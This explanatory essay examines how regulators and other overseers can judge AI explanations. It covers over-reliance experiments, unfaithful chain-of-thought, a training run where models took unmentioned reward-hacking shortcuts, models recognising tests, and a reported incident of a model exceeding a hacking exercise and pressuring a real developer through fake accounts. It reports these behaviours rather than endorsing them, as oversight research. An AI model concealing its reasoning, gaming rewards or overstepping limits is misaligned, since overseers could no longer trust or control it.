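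Suppose a bank tells a loan applicant that it would have lent to her if she had paid her bills by direct debit. If this is true of the bank's system, she can act on it, because switching to direct debit would change her score. A legislator who hears this may conclude that direct debit makes people repay their loans, and propose a scheme to promote it. But perhaps organised people are more likely both to set up direct debits and to repay, in which case the scheme would achieve nothing. The explanation is adequate for the applicant but misleads the legislator unless somebody adds a note that direct debit may not cause repayment.

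### Which kinds of expertise help

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph from hundreds of possibilities. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5 per cent of the time, and the program's suggestions raised this by about 21 percentage points. Wrong suggestions hardly reduced their accuracy.

This is weak evidence that people resist bad advice, because those who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. The 320 medical students who did the same task provide better evidence, and they deferred to the program more than the doctors did. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while for someone less experienced, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces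 them".

Expertise gave less protection against over-reliance on AI in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI system gave only a wrong label, tutors over-relied on it 66 per cent of the time and online participants 76 per cent. When both groups also read the system's reasons, without any highlighted text, their rates no longer differed significantly.

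These tutors and doctors were experts in the subject, not in AI. There is less evidence that technical training helps. In Levy and colleagues' test, people with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28 per cent and the others 30 per cent. How often people used AI made no difference either. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) found hints that people with and without a computing background differed in how understandable they found the same kind of explanation and how much confidence it gave them, but these were only their impressions. Even data scientists can be careless with explanations. Kaur and colleagues (2020) gave them tools for inspecting a model that predicted people's incomes, and the tools seemed to encourage quick judgements based on a superficial story.

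A bank regulator's knowledge of lending may therefore help her more than a general technical education would. If the bank says that applicants with short credit histories default more often, she can compare that with what she has seen at other banks. Her experience won't help her judge a claim about which parts of the network produced a score. The evidence that domain knowledge helps more than technical knowledge is thin, since a science degree is not the same as training in machine learning, and none of these studies compared the two kinds of expertise on the same task.

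### What banks and their supervisors want explained

Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed people much closer to real oversight. They held 13 interviews with 21 employees of three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities about the use of AI in consumer lending, in estimating the risk of a bank's loans and in detecting money laundering. The researchers listed ten kinds of information that an explanation might draw on and asked which mattered to a supervisor.

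The supervisors said that all ten items mattered for every use. The banks gave five sets of answers, because not every bank discussed every use. Three of the five sets each left out four to six items, including the reasons for particular outcomes and the people who designed the system. The other two nearly matched the supervisors' answers. Kuiper and colleagues conclude that banks tend to focus on explaining the model, while supervisors also want to know about the organisation around it, including how the bank tested the system and who is responsible for it.

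Some of the gap may have an innocent cause, since the bank employees may have known less about the law than the supervisors did. Requests for everything also don't reliably show what a supervisor needs. On Nyrup and Robinson's view, she would have to say what she wants to work out, and a list of ten topics doesn't do this. For money laundering, one supervisory authority had no fixed standard for a sufficient explanation and judged each system separately.

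The models in these interviews were mostly simple. One bank's mortgage system used about ten variables and a standard statistical method, so it was fairly easy to explain. More recent interviews suggest that the problem has grown. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed twenty finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators. The interviewees treated accuracy and legal compliance as essential, and said ease of understanding affected whether people trusted and used a system. Evite and colleagues also describe financial firms experimenting with language models to turn technical explanations into ordinary prose for their staff. They warn that the prose may be plausible without being faithful, the same problem as in the written explanations of moles.

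Both sets of interviews record what people want, but neither tested whether a supervisor given all ten kinds of information could predict what a system would do. None of the experiments on AI explanations described so far specifically recruited regulators, judges or legislators, so any conclusions about overseers must be inferred from results for other people.

### What helps

Forming a view first seems to help people resist bad advice. Half of Xu and colleagues' participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the program's, and the other half saw the program's answer straight away. Among doctors given written explanations, the share who were right only when the program was right was 19 percentage points higher in the group that saw its answer first. The order made no difference to average accuracy by the end, when everyone had seen each photograph both with and without the program's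 answer. Before reading the bank's account, a commissioner could likewise write down how she thinks the system should treat applicants from district 17. This would also give her an expectation to check the account against.

Another approach is to make the AI's advice easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research showing that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. It also describes an experiment in which explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while links to sources made people more likely to rely on correct suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. By analogy, letting a regulator rerun the woman's application with smaller debts would help more than providing another paragraph about debt.

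Tests of understanding can correct overconfidence, as writing an explanation did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes overconfidence. Writing an explanation may correct overconfidence about AI less well. Cadario and colleagues (2021) asked people to explain how a doctor or an AI system recognises skin cancer. Trying to explain the doctor's method lowered people's estimates of their own understanding more than trying to explain the system's. Asking people to predict the system's answers, and telling them whether they were right, is a more direct test that also shows them what they have misunderstood.

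Researchers have also tested whether people learn more when they can question a system instead of reading a fixed explanation, with mixed results. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier experiments. In one, about a program that assessed student applications, people who could adjust an explanation with sliders understood the program better but took longer. In another, about insurance, an interactive display made people more satisfied without improving their understanding. In a loan scenario, people understood more when they could explore several examples, rather than one, of what would have changed the decision.

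Kölmel and colleagues suspected that interactive displays had sometimes helped because they contained more information. They ran an experiment with 64 non-experts in which everyone could get equivalent information and request new examples as often as they liked. Some participants could choose which features the examples should change. For others, the program varied the choice at random or kept it fixed. Scores on a test of understanding did not differ between the groups. People who had control found the task more demanding and frustrating, and those with the fixed version rated their own understanding highest.

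This is a reason not to expect much from sliders, but it is weaker evidence about letting people ask questions. A commissioner who asks the bank why scores fell in January wants information that the bank's first explanation left out. An experiment that gives everyone the same information removes that benefit by design. In a conversation, the engineers can also discover that she has misunderstood something, which they can't do if she only presses a button for another example.

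### From online volunteers to overseers

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers who received a small payment. They spent between a few minutes and an hour on questions about moles, salaries or school arithmetic, and a wrong answer had little or no consequence for them. A commissioner could well do better, because she may have weeks, a staff and the power to demand more documents, and a court may review her decision. Extra time alone may not be enough, though. In the study by Levy and colleagues, which paid bonuses to the best performers, people who spent longer on a question were no more likely to get it right.

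A regulator's task also differs from that of the volunteers, who judged one output at a time in experiments where the researchers knew which outputs were wrong. A regulator usually has to decide whether a company's account of a whole system is true, and often nobody has a list of correct answers. Over-reliance would then mean accepting a false account because it reads well. The experiments on moles make that a reasonable worry, but they don't show how often it happens, and the explainer in them had nothing to gain from misleading anyone.

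The results support firmer conclusions about what should count as evidence of understanding. When a commissioner says she found an explanation clear and satisfactory, that is a poor guide to whether she could use it. Her agency could test her understanding in an afternoon. Its engineers could take a scoring system with a fault they already know about, such as the stricter limit in district 17, and write two explanations, one of which omits the fault. Commissioners would each read one, predict the scores of ten new applicants, and say what they would ask the bank next.

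## Can an AI system explain itself to its overseers?

A commissioner who reads a bank's written explanation will often have questions it doesn't answer, and the bank may take weeks to reply. She can't ask the scoring system, which produces only numbers. Suppose the bank replaces that system with a language model that reads each application and recommends a decision. She can then ask the model why it recommended refusing the woman, and keep asking until she is satisfied. But she should be satisfied only if its answers correctly describe what produced the recommendation.

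### The model as a teacher

A conversation suits pragmatic accounts of explanation better than a document does. The commissioner can say that she wants to know why the model turned down the woman rather than her brother, whereas someone writing a document would have to guess. If her question shows that she thinks the model looks applicants up in a database, the model can correct her before going on. It can also drop a technical term she doesn't recognise, or repeat the answer in Estonian.

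Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model act like a teacher, who succeeds only if the student understands. It would keep track of what the user knows, wants and misunderstands, use this to choose what to say next, and offer clarifications the user had not requested. Over many exchanges, the user would build up a picture of how the model works. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as mechanistic interpretability, which examine a network without engaging it in dialogue.

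One example builds on the experiment in which four grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, and answer questions as the player works on them. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks they can manage only with guidance.

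*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023) supports part of the proposal. In its experiment, a language model predicted which problems a weaker model would need help with and tailored its explanations to that model. The weaker model improved even on later problems that came without explanations. People may not gain as much, since experiments that let them interact with an explanation have had mixed results.

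Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to evaluate, because the conversation changes with each user's replies. They also suggest that the model write a summary at the end, because the conversation leaves no single explanation for other people to examine. A regulator would need that summary, because a court reviewing her order has to know what she relied on, and another commissioner might have received a different account of the same refusal.

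More importantly, they concede that the approach depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model might leave out the behaviour that matters most, so they think inspective methods may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. Much of an AI regulator's work is of this kind.

### How a fluent answer can be false

A language model can explain a decision in its chain of thought before making it, or afterwards when someone asks. Either explanation can be unfaithful.

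*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a simple account of how this happens to a chain of thought. Reasoning is faithful when information passes from the question through the written reasoning to the answer, and unfaithful when it passes directly from the question to the answer. The bank's model might refuse the woman because of her address and still write three sensible paragraphs about her debts. Those paragraphs would be consistent with the refusal, but the model would have refused her without them.

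A further weakness of an explanation written afterwards is that the model has to produce text that fits a decision it has already made. Its training data probably included many explanations of refused loans, so it can write a believable one whatever the real reason was.

The model also lacks the information to answer some of an overseer's questions. When asked about one application, it has no access to how it treated the other applicants from district 17 unless someone supplies those records. It also has no record of its own training. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblin metaphors to a reward by comparing scores across its training datasets, and nobody could have learned this by asking ChatGPT. Self-explanation is therefore mainly useful for explaining single outputs. A judge may need such an explanation, but it tells a regulator or a legislator much less.

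### Planting a hint

To find out whether a model reports what influenced it, researchers plant an influence of their own:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again, but add a hint that points to another answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the hint probably made the difference.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

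Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on two *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises the study as finding that reasoning models rarely mention the hints that influence their answers.

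When rates are this low, an overseer learns little from the absence of a hint in a model's reasoning. Suppose hints influenced 100 of 200 answers, and the model mentions the hint in 25 of those 100 cases and never otherwise. Of the 175 answers with no mention of a hint, 75 were still influenced by one. Finding no mention should therefore lower the overseer's estimate of the chance that a hint influenced a given answer only from 50 per cent to 43 per cent. Similarly, if the bank's model never mentions home addresses in its reasoning, that is weak evidence that it doesn't use them.

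The test is limited to influences that researchers can add and remove at will, and a sentence about a professor is not much like the many facts in a loan application. The results may also be better on harder tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as a person needs paper for long division. But it describes a 2026 finding by Boppana and colleagues that reasoning is often "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. A model can probably recommend refusing a loan without writing out any reasoning, so its reasoning about loans may be less trustworthy than its reasoning about a hard mathematical problem.

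*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) looks for a hint's influence inside the network, using *probes*, small programs trained to read particular information from a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted its use of the hint as accurately as another language model that had read all the reasoning. Once the reasoning was complete, the probes were more accurate than that other model. So the internal activity contained evidence of the hint's influence that the text did not.

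### A penalty on the wrong thing

If a model's reasoning mentions something objectionable, a developer may be tempted to train it not to write such things. In October 2026, Google described a training run that did this by accident. The run penalised a model for *reward hacking* (taking a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task), but the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

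*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

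An overseer who had counted the incriminating words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. The penalty was supposed to discourage shortcuts, but a model could avoid it just as well by taking them without mentioning them.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any product. The silence could also have had another cause, since models change in many ways during training. But in a comparable Google run without a penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. That makes the penalty the most likely cause of the silence, though it doesn't explain why shortcuts became more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

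Regulators could create the same pressure without meaning to. Suppose an agency fines a bank whenever its model gives an unlawful reason for refusing a loan. The bank could retrain the model until it stopped giving such reasons, and the refusals might not change. The agency would do better to test whether applicants with the same finances get the same answer wherever they live, and base the fine on the results.

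### Explanations that people accept

Rewarding good explanations can go wrong in a similar way. Developers already train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and they could ask people to rate explanations too. The raters would not know what had happened inside the network, so they could reward only explanations that seemed true. Suppose the model refused the woman mainly because she lives in district 17. It produces one explanation citing the district and another citing her debts. Raters find the second more reasonable, so training makes the model more likely to cite debts next time.

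Such training does harm only when the real reason isn't the most acceptable one, for instance because it is strange, embarrassing or illegal. Those are the cases an overseer most needs to hear about. People's ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in this way. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on diagnosing moles, well-written justifications of wrong diagnoses misled people more than any other kind of explanation, which suggests that raters would often be fooled.

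Language models are also very good at persuading people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI system or a person, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved opinions by a further 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

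The advantage also held in a separate study involving real money, where AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for the charity Save the Children.

Much of the AI systems' advantage came from how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A commissioner could therefore insist on short answers, which would also give her time to check each claim. Short answers can still persuade, though, since the limited system was as good as some of the best debaters in the world.

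These conversations were about public policy, and the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade. A model explaining a loan decision may have no such instruction, and a persuasive explanation may still be true. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with bad objectives could try to persuade their auditors. The systems' lead over human persuaders was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue, and a lay overseer usually knows little about how an AI system works.

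To correct the commissioner's mistakes, the teacher that Kim and colleagues propose would need information about what she believes, where she is confused and which examples she finds convincing. This would give it a further advantage as a persuader, because it could use the same information to identify a false explanation she was likely to accept.

### Predicting what the model will do next

An explanation can be tested by whether it helps people predict the model's behaviour, regardless of how convincing it sounds. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two tests. In *forward simulation*, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the observer sees the input, the output and the explanation, and predicts what the model would do if the input changed. The second is closer to what overseers need, because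 they usually know what the model did and want to know what it will do in the next case.

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026). They gave 18 language models descriptions of people and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Each model explained its answers. Five other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how that model would answer about a similar case that differed in at most two details. Most of the cases came from real records, so the changes were realistic.

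The measure is the *normalised simulatability gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with is the predictors' accuracy with the explanation, and A_without is their accuracy without it. If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it has removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 33 per cent. A negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

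All 18 models had a gain of between 11 and 37 per cent, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Chains of thought led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users.

Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer. These helped less than the model's own explanations, even when the other model was more capable. If self-explanations were just plausible stories, a more capable model should have written equally useful ones. The result suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack, which is the strongest reason to ask a system to explain itself.

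Some explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened on about 6 to 9 per cent of questions for the leading models, and up to 15 per cent for the smallest. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men. A faithful explanation would have mentioned that the pedestrians' sex affected the choice.

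When the task was to predict people's incomes, all the predictors were more likely to be wrong if the second person had a different education or occupation, but a different sex, race or age made no difference. These results give little support to the suspicion that models mainly misreport their use of sensitive facts. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the facts that matter most to the task. That is less sinister than concealment, but a lender's explanation would have to cover facts like education and occupation.

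*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a less favourable result for open-ended explanations of how models behaved in conversations. It tested two models with five predictors of varying ability. Each predictor read the conversation with or without the model's explanation, and the explanations did not improve the predictions. After extra training, the models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, but these were often wrong.

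The results may differ because the tasks did. Mayne and colleagues asked about short lists of facts, where an explanation can identify the fact that mattered, while a conversation contains far more that an explanation could cite. If so, their result is the better guide to a model that assesses loan applications, and the less favourable one to a chatbot. Neither result shows what a lay person would learn, because language models made the predictions in both cases.

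### What the model can't settle by itself

Self-explanation has the clearest advantage on two of the five conditions for an adequate explanation, answering the question asked and connecting the answer with what the explainee knows. The advantage is smaller for questions about a pattern of behaviour or about training, because the model may lack the facts.

An AI system's self-explanations support an overseer's inferences much better on some tasks than on others, so someone has to measure how well they work for the system in question before she relies on them. An agency could adapt the procedure in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which uses both people and language models as predictors. The agency's staff would predict the model's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. If they did worse with the explanation, the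 agency should stop relying on the model's explanations.

A model can't show that its own explanation is true. If the commissioner asks whether it is sure that the woman's debts were the reason, its second answer is no more reliable than its first. She can learn more by asking for predictions. Suppose the model predicts that it would have made the same recommendation if the woman had lived in district 3. The commissioner's staff can rerun the application with that address, several times in case the answers vary. If the model now usually recommends approval, its prediction was false. The model's fluency is useful here because it lets the commissioner get a testable claim in plain language within a minute.

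Methods that look inside the model can help show how the network arrives at a recommendation, which reruns don't. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate a model's internal activity into words as it writes each piece of its reasoning, and train a program to detect from this record where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internal parts, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. If disabling the part that handles addresses changed the recommendation, that would be evidence against a claim by the model that only debts had mattered.

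Such checks may become more important. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release for the properties that let people catch an AI system doing something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A commissioner could hold the conversation with the model herself, but she would need engineers to alter its parts or interpret its internal activity. She would then depend on their account as well as the model's.

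## Can overseers rely on experts instead of understanding?

People rely on experts for much they don't understand. A patient takes a pill because trials showed it works, even though she and her doctor may not know how. A commissioner could treat an AI system the same way, by asking how often it is right and leaving its workings to the engineers.

### Evidence that it works

The philosopher Alex John London defended this approach in 2019, writing about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know why lithium steadies moods. Theories about mechanisms have often misled them. Surgeons long preferred drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue made recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large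 doses of beta-carotene to try to prevent it. More of them developed the disease than in the comparison group, and more died.

London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is better evidence than a plausible explanation. Choosing a less accurate diagnostic system because people can follow its reasoning would lead to avoidable deaths. London wants regulators to approve an AI system only for tasks on which testers have measured its accuracy, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses.

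Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), adds that people usually want explanations in order to achieve something else, which they can often do more directly. If a regulator suspects that the bank's system treats one district unfairly, she can compare the scores of people with the same finances in different districts without knowing how the system calculates them.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that people are justified in believing a system's output if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives the right answer most of the time. Evidence of reliability includes checks that the program does what its designers intended, comparisons of its results with reality, its record of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts in the field. They add that a reliable prediction is not enough to decide what to do.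 For example, a doctor who trusts a prediction about a tumour still has to ask what the patient wants.

This is a strong argument about licensing. If the bank's system predicts defaults accurately in every district and treats people with the same finances alike, the commissioner may need little else. But testers have to know what to look for. In a well-known study, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the models learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died.

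London replies that the predictions were correct about who would die under existing care, and that a hospital should test a model on the decision it wants to make. That is good advice, but the researchers noticed the problem because one of their models was a list of rules they could read, and the accuracy figures had not revealed it. Explanations can therefore help testers decide what to test. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working understanding of a system and the accuracy of doctors who use it.

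### How an AI system differs from a medicine

Testing is less informative about rare disasters. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. After 30,000 tests without a failure, they can be equally confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. That rate would be excellent for a bank's scoring system, but an AI agent that carries out a million tasks a day could then fail a hundred times a day, and one failure might be catastrophic.

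The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Unlike a pill in a drug trial, some AI models can tell when someone is testing them. This was the main disagreement that METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had with a report by Anthropic in March. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model was safe.

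A later case shows why this is a problem for the reliability argument. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

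Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. Training may have improved, or the newer models may recognise the test. Either would produce good results, but only improved training would give an overseer reason to expect good behaviour outside the test. She can't find out which it is by running more tests of the same kind, so she needs an explanation of why the models passed.

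### Choosing between experts

The commissioner can't run or interpret such tests herself, so most of her evidence of reliability is testimony. John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this is normal, even among scientists. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If knowing a result required having all the evidence for it, nobody would know that paper's result. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because a layperson who tries to settle a technical question alone will probably do worse than one who defers to experts.

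That advice gives out when the experts disagree. Alvin Goldman asks in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can reasonably choose between two of them, and lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives and how each answers the other
- whether other experts agree with one side
- what people qualified to judge expertise, including those who award credentials, think of each expert
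- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

Suppose a developer says its new model is safe to release and an outside evaluator says it isn't. The commissioner may be unable to follow their arguments about training methods, but she can notice that the developer never answered one of the evaluator's objections. Goldman regards this as some evidence in the evaluator's favour, though a quick and fluent speaker may seem to win without being right. Confidentiality can also distort the exchange, because the developer may be able to stop the evaluator from using its best evidence in public.

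Agreement among experts is persuasive only if they reached their views separately. Suppose every expert is right 80 per cent of the time. Each independent opinion then multiplies the odds in favour of a view by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four. The developer and the evaluator disagree, so their opinions cancel out. If three more experts run their own tests and side with the developer, the odds in its favour rise to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If the three would have believed the developer's report whatever it said, the odds stay even.

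Many evaluations fall between these extremes. In September, METR (2026) assessed the AI research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1, relying mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own. If Anthropic's figures had been wrong, METR might well have repeated the mistake.

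Finding people qualified to judge the evaluators is harder, because the field is too young to have settled credentials like those in medicine or accountancy. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, partly so that outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks this would also make it harder for companies to hire overly friendly evaluators. The commissioner could then ask university researchers whether an evaluation was sound.

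The developer wants to sell the model, and an evaluator may want to keep its access to the developer's systems. METR worked on Mythos 5.1 without pay, but it notes that Anthropic could review and edit its summary. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

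METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic, which gives some reason to think these ties don't determine its conclusions. Its first assessment of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreed with Anthropic. But in May 2026 METR found that a later report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026). This disagreement doesn't establish that METR was right.

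Goldman points out that a novice can sometimes check an expert's record without understanding the subject. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still go outside on the predicted day and see whether it happens. Predictions of catastrophe are much harder to check. If the developer puts the chance of one this year at 1 per cent and the evaluator puts it at 5, a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence for the developer's estimate, because the developer gave that outcome a 99 per cent chance and the evaluator gave it 95. The commissioner would learn more by asking both for predictions she can check within months, such as how often the next model will break the rules of a particular test.

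### Safety cases

A developer can make its claims easier to examine by writing a *safety case*, an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case divides a main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that someone can inspect. Britain made offshore oil companies write safety cases after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

For example, a developer might claim that an AI agent will not cause serious damage while testing software. The developer could support this by claiming that the agent can't leave its test environment, that monitoring software would detect an escape within a minute, and that engineers could then shut the agent down in time. As evidence for the claim about monitoring, the developer might report how many staged escapes the monitoring software caught.

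Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four kinds of argument that a developer might use:

- *Inability*: the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, even if it tries.
- *Control*: it might be capable, but safeguards would stop it.
- *Trustworthiness*: it could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards, but it will behave as its developers intend.
- *Deference*: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

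A safety case explains why the developer believes that releasing the system is acceptable, and it need not describe the mechanism behind the model's behaviour. Chajewska and Halpern distinguish this kind of explanation, of why someone believes a fact, from an explanation of the fact itself. A commissioner often has to judge the developer's reasons. She can see that the example depends on the monitoring software, ask a specialist whether a minute is fast enough, and ask who staged the escapes. She still relies on experts, but each answers a narrower question.

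A safety case can also give the false impression that somebody has checked everything. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had missed the danger and had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards they identified unresolved. They had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The firm acting as independent adviser approved the work without reading it properly.

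### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long argument of this type about *misalignment*, in which AI models pursue aims their developers did not intend. As of 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low.

Anthropic's argument has eight main claims. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that would affect their behaviour generally. It bases the second judgement on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it tried to produce misalignment through training, the way it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but harm from the severe, unnoticed kind only "somewhat likely"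 to be. One limitation it states is that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but they based this mostly on only one of Anthropic's reasons.

| Why the risk might be low | What Anthropic claimed | What METR concluded | What could change it |
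|---|---|---|---|
| The models couldn't cause a catastrophe without someone noticing | Strong covert abilities are unlikely | Limited capabilities are the main reason to think the risk is low | A more capable model |
| The models wouldn't try | Severe, general misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely | The report is "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" | New training methods, or evidence that models behave well only in tests |
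| Safeguards would stop them | Catastrophic harm is likely or somewhat likely to be mitigated, depending on the misalignment | Safeguards are not the main reason, and monitoring is weaker than the public evidence suggests | Weaker monitoring, or models that learn to avoid it |

METR also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This makes its agreement less reassuring, because a result of "low" is poor evidence of low risk if the method would produce the same result when the risk was higher.

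Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. They could judge whether the argument held together and whether the cited evidence was strong enough, but they did not draw on tests of their own or on Anthropic's wider records. If Anthropic had left out an incident by mistake, they might not have known.

METR saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the published report, and they led METR to think less of the company's monitoring. Readers can't examine these examples, but they know from METR that the hidden evidence was less favourable to Anthropic than the published evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had found the public version reassuring only if Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. METR's remark doesn't show that Anthropic did this, but it gives readers a reason to discount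 what the company published about monitoring.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or removed parts of it, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions. The company deserves some credit for letting criticism through. Under such terms, though, the public might never see a harsher review.

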